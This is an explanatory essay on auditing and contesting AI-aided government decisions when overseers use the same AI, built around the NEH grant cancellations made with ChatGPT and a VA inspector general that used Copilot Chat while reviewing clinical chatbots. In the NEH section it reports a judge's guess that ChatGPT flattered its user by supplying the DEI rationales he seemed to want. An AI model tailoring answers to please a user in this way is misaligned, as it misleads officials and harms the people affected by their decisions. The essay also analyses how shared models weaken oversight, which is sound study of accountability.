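# Auditing and contesting AI-aided official decisions when the overseers use the same AI

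## How AI enters official decisions, and what the red-queen problem is

Governments use AI to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to inspect and which grants to fund. An AI-aided decision is an official decision in which an AI system sorted, summarised, scored, drafted or decided any part, even if a person signed it. Courts, auditors and inspectors check official decisions, and the people affected can contest them through internal review, an appeal or a court. Some courts, auditors and inspectors now use AI too, and it can be the same commercial AI that the agency used. Whether the checking still works depends partly on the law, partly on the technology and partly on practical matters such as who kept which document.

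Many of the systems involved are general-purpose tools such as chatbots. A tool runs on an AI model, the trained program that produces the output, and the supplier can change the model without renaming the tool. The user gives the tool a prompt, which is an instruction plus any accompanying material. Some systems keep a log, an automatic record of inputs, outputs and settings, but others keep no record at all.

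### Where AI comes in

In an invented case, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine claims a disability benefit. Her file runs to 140 pages, and page 96 is a letter from a surgeon who writes that she cannot stand for longer than ten minutes. The benefits officer has thirty files to clear that day, so he pastes this one into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. The summary covers her work history and two older, more optimistic medical reports, but omits the surgeon's letter. The officer reads the summary, finds nothing in it that rules out standing work, and refuses the claim.

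In this case AI was used only for the summary, but it could have been used at four other points. Before the officer opened the file, software could have sorted it into a pile for quick handling. It could also have scored how likely the claimant was to qualify or to be lying. After the officer had decided, the chatbot could have drafted the refusal letter and included reasons he never had. Or a system could have decided the claim without anyone reading the file.

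Agencies were doing several of these things before chatbots arrived. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) described three tools at the US Social Security Administration. One grouped similar disability cases so that judges could handle them together, another identified claims likely to succeed in full to save the cost of a hearing, and a third checked judges' draft decisions for errors. Arkansas went further in 2016, when it hired a software company to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs. The program cut an amputee's home care on the ground that the patient had no "foot problems".

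*AI in Regulation*, a guide for New Zealand's regulators from the country's Ministry for Regulation, separates predictive AI, which learns from past data to classify or score, from generative AI, which produces text. Predictive systems tend to repeat any unfairness in past decisions, and generative systems can produce confident statements with no basis in fact. The missing letter is a different kind of failure, and it is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing in the text gives a reader reason to look for it. The officer might have been wary anyway, but people tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is known as automation bias.

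The ministry advises using AI for the fast work of scanning, sorting and summarising, and leaving the slow work of weighing evidence to people. This is sensible, but the two are hard to separate. Choosing what goes into a one-page summary of 140 pages already involves weighing evidence, and in the invented case that choice decided the outcome. The ministry also warns that decisions can gradually become more automated without anyone consciously choosing it.

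### What the claimant and the auditor can do

Suppose the claimant wants to contest the refusal. Many legal systems require agencies to give reasons, so the letter has to explain why the agency refused her claim. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation tells regulators that this duty stays the same when AI has informed the decision, and that the legally authorised decision-maker remains responsible, whatever the tool or vendor did.

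An appeal takes her case to a second decision-maker, inside the agency or on a tribunal, who can usually look at the evidence afresh and substitute a different answer. Judicial review is narrower. The court asks whether the agency decided lawfully, and a judge who would have granted the benefit may still have to let the refusal stand. In the United States the court normally works from the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the court to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which means, roughly, one that the agency did not reach by reasoning. Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, picks out two ways to fail that test: the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.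 (Some programmes have their own test. In Social Security disability cases the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings.)

In an audit, a body outside the decision-making process examines a system or a batch of decisions and reports whether it meets stated requirements. An audit can begin without a complaint.

The surgeon's letter was in the file, so it is in the administrative record, and on paper the agency considered it. Only the summary shows that the officer never saw the letter. If nobody kept the summary, the claimant has very little evidence of the omission.

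Salem argues in The Regulatory Review that nobody can be sure what a model took into account, and that the reason a model gives when asked may not be the one that drove its output. People can also write down an acceptable reason for a decision they made for a forbidden one, and courts deal with this by policing procedure. Salem doubts that courts should extend this workaround to AI. Officials swear an oath, have whistleblower protection and work under freedom-of-information law, none of which applies to a model. AI is also optional for an agency in a way that human staff are not.

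That argument is strong against a system that decides alone but weaker against a chatbot that summarises, because a person can find a missing letter without seeing inside the model. Comparing the one-page summary with the 140 pages it covers takes a few hours. This works only if the summary still exists and whoever does the comparison does not hand the job to the same chatbot.

Re-running the tool is a poor substitute for keeping its output. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. An auditor who repeats the officer's prompt a year later may get a summary that includes the letter, and learn little about the summary the officer read.

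### How much AI governments use

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases", or individual applications of AI to a task. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that use cases at 11 selected agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI use cases rose about ninefold over the same period, from 32 to 282.

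The next inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses across the government for 2025. The growth rate depends on which 2024 figure is used. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compares the total with 1,757 the year before, a rise of 105%. Brookings puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 base of about 2,130. NASA accounts for a good deal of the increase. FedScoop reported that the agency listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260%. Without NASA in either year, Brookings' 69% falls to about 50%. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, as well as NASA's increase.

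Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached the pilot stage or full deployment, and many of the rest may never be used in a case.

The figures on high-impact AI matter most for audit and appeal. This federal category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, and agencies must apply minimum safeguards to it. Brookings counted 445 such uses in 2025, about 12% of the total, and found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That information covers testing, impact assessments, monitoring and routes of appeal, which is roughly what an auditor would ask for first.

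The chatbot in the invented case might not appear among the 445. The 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the 2025 rules narrowed this to AI that forms "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. A benefits officer could likewise say that the file was the basis for the decision and the summary was an aid. The chatbot might also have no entry of its own. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report common off-the-shelf products in consolidated form, because listing every instance would be impracticable. This is a reasonable paperwork policy,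 but it makes the inventories weakest on the ordinary commercial tools that an agency and its overseers are most likely to share.

A September 2026 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching for federal documents on this subject needs to use both the old and new terms. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so a system called "SI" is not necessarily more capable than one called "AI". Statutes still use the old term, and the FDA (2026), the US regulator of food and medicines, warns on its website that readers may see both.

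### The red queen

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice runs as fast as she can beside the Red Queen and gets nowhere. The Queen explains that in her country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the scene in a 1973 paper, *A New Evolutionary Law*. Van Valen found in the fossil record that, within a given group of organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out stayed about the same however long it had lasted. If N₀ lineages start together, the number left after time t is N₀e^(−δt), with a constant extinction rate δ, and half are gone after (ln 2)/δ. This is odd because δ should fall as lineages age if adaptation makes them safer. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. Predators and prey both get faster, for example, and neither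 becomes more secure. Biologists have since disputed how constant the extinction rate is, but the picture of rivals running to stand still spread well beyond biology.

The phrase has had a somewhat different meaning in AI policy. In *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, former US Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler used "the Red Queen problem" to describe how quickly developers outpace the rules, and he proposed a more agile regulator as the remedy. In auditing and appeals, the red-queen problem starts one step later, when the overseer has adopted AI to keep pace and that AI needs oversight too.

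In a hypothetical case, an agency decides 1,000 claims a month and a review office has the staff to read 100 of them, or one in ten. With AI, the agency decides 5,000, and the office's share drops to one in fifty. The office then buys AI too and reviews 500 claims, which brings it back to one in ten. It now reviews five times as many claims to cover the same share as before, and those reviews rely on AI output that should itself be checked.

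The biological comparison breaks down in one respect. Foxes and rabbits do not get their legs from the same supplier.

### Shared errors, shared suppliers and sheer volume

People who worry about overseers using AI tend to combine three separate claims, and a case can support one without bearing on the others. Each claim can be checked against the documented cases of 2025 and 2026, which range from grants that US officials cancelled with ChatGPT's help to an inspector general (an independent watchdog inside a federal department) whose office used the chatbot it was inspecting.

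One claim is that overseer and overseen will make the same mistakes because they use the same model. If the appeals office summarises the warehouse worker's file with the model the officer used, the summary may well omit the same letter. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same faults. How strongly real models' errors coincide is an empirical question. Showing that two offices used the same model also takes more evidence than a shared product name.

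The claim about suppliers would hold even if the overseer's AI and the agency's AI never made the same errors. An overseer that relies on a company's AI for its daily work is badly placed to judge that company's AI, because it has a stake in the product and may know no more about how it works than any other customer. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses whose origin Brookings could establish, and Salem notes in The Regulatory Review that commercial licences often leave the vendor in control of a tool's design and training data. The two problems can occur separately. An auditor who runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers may share errors with an agency that uses the same model, but it doesn't depend on a vendor's goodwill. If the auditor instead uses the agency's supplier but chooses a different model, it may avoid the shared errors while still depending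 on that supplier.

The volume and speed of AI-aided decisions may also force overseers to automate or give up, though this seems less likely for auditors than for appeals offices. The federal inventories do not show how many decisions are involved, because they count uses of AI, and one use may affect a dozen files or a million. An auditor who reads 400 randomly chosen files can estimate an agency's error rate to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the agency made ten thousand decisions or ten million. But if one decision in a thousand is disastrously wrong, a sample of 400 will miss all of the disasters about two times in three. An appeals office cannot sample, because everyone who appeals needs an answer. If AI lets an agency refuse five times as many people, and they appeal at the old rate, the office has five times as many files to read.

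## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In the first three days of April 2025, US officials ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museum exhibits and books. Recipients sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and in May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon held that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the officials behind them had no power to make them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, her 143-page ruling, sets out the prompt the officials gave ChatGPT, many of its answers, and what the officials did with them.

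### From spreadsheet to termination notice

The NEH normally awards grants slowly. Panels of experts review an application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens gives its view, and the chair decides. Ending a grant early was very rare. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember "a couple" of cases, and in the ones he described the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

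In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created that year to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

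The next day Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet, which held a short description of each project. Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He entered the descriptions into ChatGPT, each time with the same prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not open the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites.

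Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the lists of grants to cancel, where each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a "DEI Rationale". Cavanaugh testified that the final list combined their own picks with the staff's. In effect, a grant was at risk of cancellation if either the staff or ChatGPT had flagged it. Fox used the staff's "not applicable" ratings to decide where to look next. Those ratings could have served as a check on ChatGPT, because people who knew the field had already found no link to DEI in those projects.

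A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. On 1 April Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counted 1,057 that officials had labelled as DEI and ended for that reason alone, so roughly 420 were cancelled without the label. Even error-free answers from ChatGPT would probably have saved few of the grants.

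The notices carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had typed in the signature and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end. When the challengers' lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that several did not support the label. One concerned a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said the rationale "mischaracterizes the grant". He had noticed weak rationales in April without knowing where they came from, so the errors cannot have been hard to see. But he had no say in the decisions, and in an email that month he told Fox that "it's your decision".

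### Plastics and whales

One of the cancelled grants was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic". According to the project description, plastics companies went from city to city between 1950 and 1980, persuading or forcing officials to rewrite building codes and waste programmes in their favour. ChatGPT answered "Yes", the project relates to DEI, because the description shows the industry influencing officials to favour plastics, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes. This explanation is a fair summary of the project, but it contains nothing about race, sex, disability or any other group of people, so it gives no support to the "Yes".

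The answer is odd in two smaller ways. It is about 170 characters long, well over the limit, and it ends with the tag "#DEI", though the prompt as quoted in the opinion has no instruction to add one. Either the model did not follow its instructions or it was given others that the opinion does not quote.

A museum wanted to design an exhibit on the history of whaling for a new pavilion. Its description promised an "inclusive, inquiry-based" experience, which ChatGPT labelled as in line with DEI principles because of the word "inclusive". People who write grant applications use that word to mean that all visitors will get something out of the exhibit.

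She also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and so supplied them. This is possible, since chatbots tend to go along with their users, but she offered it as a guess. The wording of the prompt may explain as much, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to an undefined idea that includes culture, history and identity. Putting the verdict before the explanation can't have helped either. A language model produces its text in order, so unless it reasons before it answers, as some models do, the explanation has to fit a verdict it has already given. Fox could have learned a lot by defining DEI, deleting "at all" and testing the prompt on thirty grants he had read properly.

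The mistakes were at least visible, because each answer was in a spreadsheet near the description it was based on. Any reader can compare the two in under a minute.

ChatGPT got some things right. It flagged an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The judge accepted that some of the flagged projects were logically connected to themes people discuss under the heading of DEI, but this did not change the legal outcome.

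### The ruling and the appeal

The judge decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, because nobody could seriously dispute the key facts. One of her three grounds was that DOGE lacked authority, since Congress had given power over NEH grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decisions and DOGE had only advised him, but his email and the officials' own testimony suggested otherwise. The government had also weakened its position by telling the Supreme Court in a different case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

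Another ground was freedom of speech. NEH grants fund the speech of private scholars and institutions, and the government may not take that money back because it dislikes their views. The government replied that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon agreed that Congress can limit what a programme funds, but Congress had set no such limit here. The statute directs the NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture. The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers therefore did not matter, because officials were penalising a perceived viewpoint whether or not the project expressed it.

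The last ground was equal protection. The judge held that officials had used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and national origin, with no rational link to a legitimate government interest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case history of one of the two lawsuits the court heard together. Much of the evidence was ChatGPT's wording. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists grants whose official rationale was that they concerned a "Black lawyer", a "woman writer" or "Jewish writers".

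The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The judge rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

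This part of the ruling is the most useful to people contesting other AI-aided decisions, because it stops an agency from blaming its software. But the case was an easy one, since the prompt contained the forbidden question and nobody reviewed the answers. If an agency instead asked a neutral question, such as which applications are well written, the model might mark down applicants from one ethnic group without anyone intending it. The government would still be responsible for the decision, but challengers would find it much harder to prove intentional discrimination.

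McMahon did not hold that using AI to choose which grants to cancel is unlawful in itself. Her reasoning on authority and free speech would apply equally to Fox's keyword search, or to an intern choosing grants by hand. She left open the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court can hear such claims about cancelled grants, and because deciding them would not have changed the remedy. So there is no ruling on whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it adopts a chatbot's one-line answers without reading them. For most people this is the question that matters. McMahon's reasoning would not help the warehouse worker who was refused a benefit, for example, because she has no free-speech claim and the proper official signed her letter.

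The judge ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from enforcing them or spending the money elsewhere. She also certified a class, so the order covers grant-holders who never sued. Anyone who wants an order for payment may still need to file a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The challengers have also appealed. Their appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programmes, which the judge had declined to review, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement from the learned societies' council.

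### How the challengers got the prompt

The version of the termination notice quoted in the opinion refers to the agency's needs and priorities, the President's agenda and an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. It doesn't mention DEI or AI, so nobody could have learned of ChatGPT's role from it.

In September 2025 the government filed an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH, and wanted the court to decide the case on that record alone. None of the documents showed who had selected the grants or how, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI, so a court relying on them would not have learned that a chatbot was involved.

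The challengers got further because of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Courts seldom allow it when they review an agency's decision on the administrative record. The judge allowed it here because the lawsuit was mainly about free speech, and in December she also found that the record was incomplete. She ordered the government to search DOGE's files as well as the NEH's, and in January 2026 the challengers received about 3,700 more documents. The government withheld 96, claiming they were privileged, but lost that argument. By mid-February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the judge had written "Produce the documents now" on a motion. The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

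McMahon's evidence for the wording of the prompt is a column of 1,162 cells in one of the spreadsheets and the government's admission that the wording was correct. She does not cite any log from OpenAI. The prompt seems to have survived because Fox worked in a spreadsheet and the government still had the file. If he had typed it into a chat window and cleared the chat afterwards, there might have been no record of it, even if rules required him to keep his prompts. Other messages may well be gone. The challengers asked for sanctions, alleging that McDonald had set his Signal messages to delete themselves after a few days, and that Cavanaugh had used Signal to share weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants.

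The same judge ruled on the case before and after discovery, so comparing her rulings gives a rough idea of how much of this evidence the challengers needed. In July 2025, when she knew nothing about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's role, she found that they would probably win on free speech but had not shown that they would probably win on lack of authority. Ten months later they won on both, and also on equal protection, a claim they had added only after seeing the documents.

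The free-speech claim would probably have succeeded without the prompt, because officials had been open about their aims. DOGE had posted in May 2025 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The claim about authority needed the emails and the testimony. The equal-protection claim depended heavily on the spreadsheet, where officials had recorded, grant by grant, that the problem was a woman or a Jewish writer. Getting this evidence took about eight months from the first complaint and required several national organisations with lawyers who kept going back to the judge.

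People challenging benefit formulas had faced a similar fight years earlier. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho adults with developmental disabilities sued over the formula that the state used to set their care budgets. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants needed the court's help to get it, and they also needed the data behind it. The state had thrown away about two-thirds of its historical records as unusable before it built the formula. In 2016 a federal judge held that the results were so unreliable that the system violated due process. In Arkansas, where software had cut home care for the amputee with no "foot problems", lawyers from Legal Aid had to obtain the scoring rules and question the people responsible for them. They learned that the software company had left out problems related to diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy. As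 with the NEH grants, the errors did not decide the case. A state judge struck the system down in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

The claimants in those two states had an advantage over the NEH's grant-holders because a formula gives the same result every time. An expert who has the formula and a claimant's answers can recalculate the budget and show exactly where it went wrong. Re-running Fox's prompt would not reliably reproduce ChatGPT's original answers, and the judge's account of the procedure does not name the model that ChatGPT was using in March 2025. If the government had handed over the prompt but lost the answers, the challengers could have shown that the question was bad, but not what ChatGPT had answered about the plastics or the whales.

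## An inspector general using the chatbot it inspected

In the NEH case, a spreadsheet column showed which words had come from ChatGPT. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. Its clinicians use chatbots to draft notes for patients' medical records, but nobody can tell afterwards which notes a chatbot drafted. These notes can affect more than treatment, because the department also relies on medical records when it decides disability claims.

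The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reviewed this use between October 2025 and February 2026 and found very little oversight. The office also uses one of the chatbots in its inspections, and its inspectors used it to prepare their report on the chatbots.

### The review

The department's AI inventory lists 367 systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The inspectors looked at VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose tools that staff may use with patient information. A clinician pastes in part of a record or a consultation transcript, adds a prompt, and gets back text that can go into the patient's record or inform a treatment decision. During the review neither tool could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. The department has since turned on web search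 in Copilot Chat.

The inspectors began on 14 October 2025, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and finished their analysis on 5 February 2026. They thought one problem was too serious to hold for the final report, so VA OIG published a short memorandum on 15 January, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the department's health-care arm, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two small teams, one with three staff, were running the work through an informal collaboration. They had introduced the chatbots for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

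The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. The inspectors could not establish how many clinicians used the tools because the department had no way to measure this, so they used activity in staff discussion channels instead. One channel, for feedback on VA GPT, had 10,997 active users in 90 days, and another had 4,835. These numbers indicate interest more than clinical use. The larger channel had 1,303 posts and replies, so at most about one user in eight wrote anything, and many users may not treat patients.

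The prompts are better evidence. Two employees had built an application for sharing them. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classified 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summaries and six had other purposes. The department did not test the prompts or evaluate what they produced. The inspectors treated the 135 as a sample of all the prompts staff write. This may make the department look better than it should, since people who share their prompts have probably put some thought into them.

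The inspectors also searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and they found no mention of AI in any of them. But the system had no category for AI, and someone reporting a wrong dose may not know that a chatbot wrote the note behind it, so the search does not show whether chatbots had contributed to errors. Because AI-written notes are not labelled, investigators cannot check afterwards. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

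### High-impact AI and the search-engine comparison

OMB set the rules on high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum merged two categories from the 2024 rules, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into the single category of high-impact AI. In health care, this category includes AI that serves as a principal basis for diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment.

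An agency that uses AI for a high-impact purpose must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide ways to appeal, all of which the federal inventory asks about. The agency must also train the people who use the AI, provide human oversight, and consult users and the public.

The department did apply these safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it was piloting that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It did not apply them to VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although most of the shared clinical prompts were for much the same task. The department must therefore test the scribe before a doctor uses it to draft a note, but no such requirement applies if the doctor pastes a transcript of the same consultation into Copilot Chat.

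VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rightly called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds links to websites whereas a chat tool generates new text. A doctor who searches for a drug interaction still has to open a page and read it, but one who asks a chat tool to summarize a patient's history may read only the summary.

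The problem is partly that the rules classify each use of AI, but a department gives its staff a tool with many uses. Staff can use Copilot Chat to reword an email or to summarise a psychiatric history. Applying safeguards to the whole tool would burden staff who are only rewording an email, and applying none would leave the psychiatric history unprotected. The leaders also had some support in the memorandum, which tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". One leader described the guidance as being to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The Federation of American Scientists has warned that federal AI governance is becoming fragmented, with uneven protection for the people affected, and at VA that protection could differ between two consultations in the same clinic.

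The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

- review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks;
- evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should be adapted for the chat tools;
- build AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report AI-related incidents.

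The Under Secretary agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. The department promised guidance on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety centre had already begun work on adding AI to the error-reporting system. In June 2026 VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open.

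The recommendations are milder than the findings. The department can satisfy the second by evaluating the safeguards and deciding against them. The inspectors did not explicitly recommend labelling AI-written notes in any of the three, although they had explained why the lack of a label was a problem. The department's reply mentions "transparency mechanisms", which might include a label.

### Copilot Chat in the inspectors' own work

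Graham (2026) reported on 14 September, in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, that the inspector general's office was using Copilot Chat to review inspection data. The office had been disclosing this since at least May. A method note at the back of VA OIG's *Mental Health Inspection of the VA Ann Arbor Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026), dated 19 May, describes the practice. Almost the same paragraph appears in the June report on the chatbots and in VA OIG's *Mental Health Inspection of the VA Boston Healthcare System in Brockton, Massachusetts* (2026), dated 2 September.

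According to the note, the team used "peer-reviewed standardized, structured, and evaluated prompts" to review material such as interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. The note says the team then confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. The paragraph is evidently boilerplate, since it mentions physical observations even in the June report, which was based on interviews, documents and data. Readers therefore can't tell which evidence the team put through Copilot Chat, or whether it included the interviews about Copilot Chat.

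The office also uses AI to transcribe and summarise recorded interviews, according to VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025). Some of the transcripts that Copilot Chat reviews may therefore be AI-generated.

The *Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the office's fairly strict approval process. An employee who wants to use AI for something new fills in a questionnaire, and a subcommittee of senior leaders and specialists in technology, law and privacy discusses the proposal. The subcommittee can withdraw approval if the use breaks the rules. The process includes testing before deployment and a plan for monitoring.

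| | Clinicians' use, as the inspectors found it | The inspectors' own use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff write and share their own, and the department does not evaluate them | Standard prompts, which the office says are peer-reviewed and evaluated |
| Approval | General permission to use the tools with patient information | A subcommittee reviews each type of use |
| Checking the output | The individual clinician's responsibility | The team compares it with the source material |
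| Disclosure | No label on AI-written notes | A standard paragraph at the back of each report, with no marking of particular passages |
| Measured error rate | None | None published in the reports |
| High-impact? | No | No |

The office does much of what it wanted the department to do about prompts and checking. It does not class its own use as high-impact because, it says, its health-care inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions or actions. This is defensible, because an inspection report leads to recommendations and does not establish anyone's legal liability. But a doctor who reads, corrects and signs a chatbot's draft could give the same reason. When VA leaders pointed to the user's responsibility, the inspectors were not satisfied and suggested testing prompts for error rates. The inspectors tell readers of their own reports that someone evaluated the prompts, but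 not what the evaluation found.

### What a shared chatbot could hide

The inspectors examined how the tools were governed. They read policies, minutes and internal messages and interviewed leaders, but did not test the tools' output or compare AI-written notes with the consultations behind them. The error rates in the June report come from Elham Asgari and colleagues' 2025 study of AI-generated clinical documentation. In that study, 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. The rates at VA could be higher or lower.

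The crudest version of the worry, that Copilot Chat cleared its own clinical notes, does not apply here because the inspectors never set out to judge the notes. The main findings are also easy to confirm without AI. Anyone with access can look up how the department classified Copilot Chat and whether the error-reporting system has a category for AI, and the department did not dispute either point. There is also no sign that using a Microsoft product made the inspectors lenient towards it, since they treated it no better than the department's own chatbot.

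Copilot Chat could still have affected what they noticed. Suppose a hospital manager mentions once, in a ninety-minute interview, that a nurse caught a wrong dose in an AI-written note, and the chatbot's summary leaves this out. A team member checks every sentence of the summary against the transcript and finds them all accurate. This check catches inventions, but it misses omissions unless somebody also reads the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to save. In Asgari's study, the rate of major inventions was about 0.7% and the rate of major omissions about 0.6%, so checking only for inventions would miss a good share of the serious errors.

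The inspectors who conducted an interview may well remember the remark about the dose, and the June report names a core team of only four. Their memory gives some protection in a small review, but less when one person conducts the interview and another writes it up from the summary months later.

Any summarising tool carries this risk, even one the department has never used. Sharing the tool adds to the risk only if Copilot Chat tends to overlook the same things when it reads as it leaves out when it writes. Experiments on shared errors could measure how much this adds. The June report doesn't name the AI model behind Copilot Chat, so it is also unclear whether the inspectors and the clinicians used the same one.

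Much of the evidence in the hospital inspections starts with what inspectors see in person, not with a chatbot. In November 2025 inspectors walked through the psychiatric wards at Brockton and found fittings and loose equipment that patients could use to harm themselves. The hospital's staff had recorded the toilets, sinks and plumbing as meeting the safety requirements. An AI model given only the hospital's records would have had no basis for flagging a problem. Copilot Chat may have processed the inspectors' notes, but only after people had seen the rooms and taken photographs.

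The inspectors also reviewed 50 randomly chosen patient records at Brockton, a kind of evidence that AI could undermine before any inspector sees it. They counted how many records documented a conversation about the risks and benefits of newly prescribed medication. They expected at least 90%, but found 78% at Brockton and 20% at Ann Arbor. The count measures what clinicians wrote down, not whether the conversation took place. If a chatbot's prompt lists informed consent as part of a good note, the chatbot may add the usual sentence even when there was no conversation. Compliance would then rise on paper, and unless AI-written notes were labeled, the inspectors could not separate them from the rest. Brockton responded to the finding by making the consent field compulsory in its note template, but a chatbot can fill in that field too. Banning AI from the inspector general's office would not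 prevent this.

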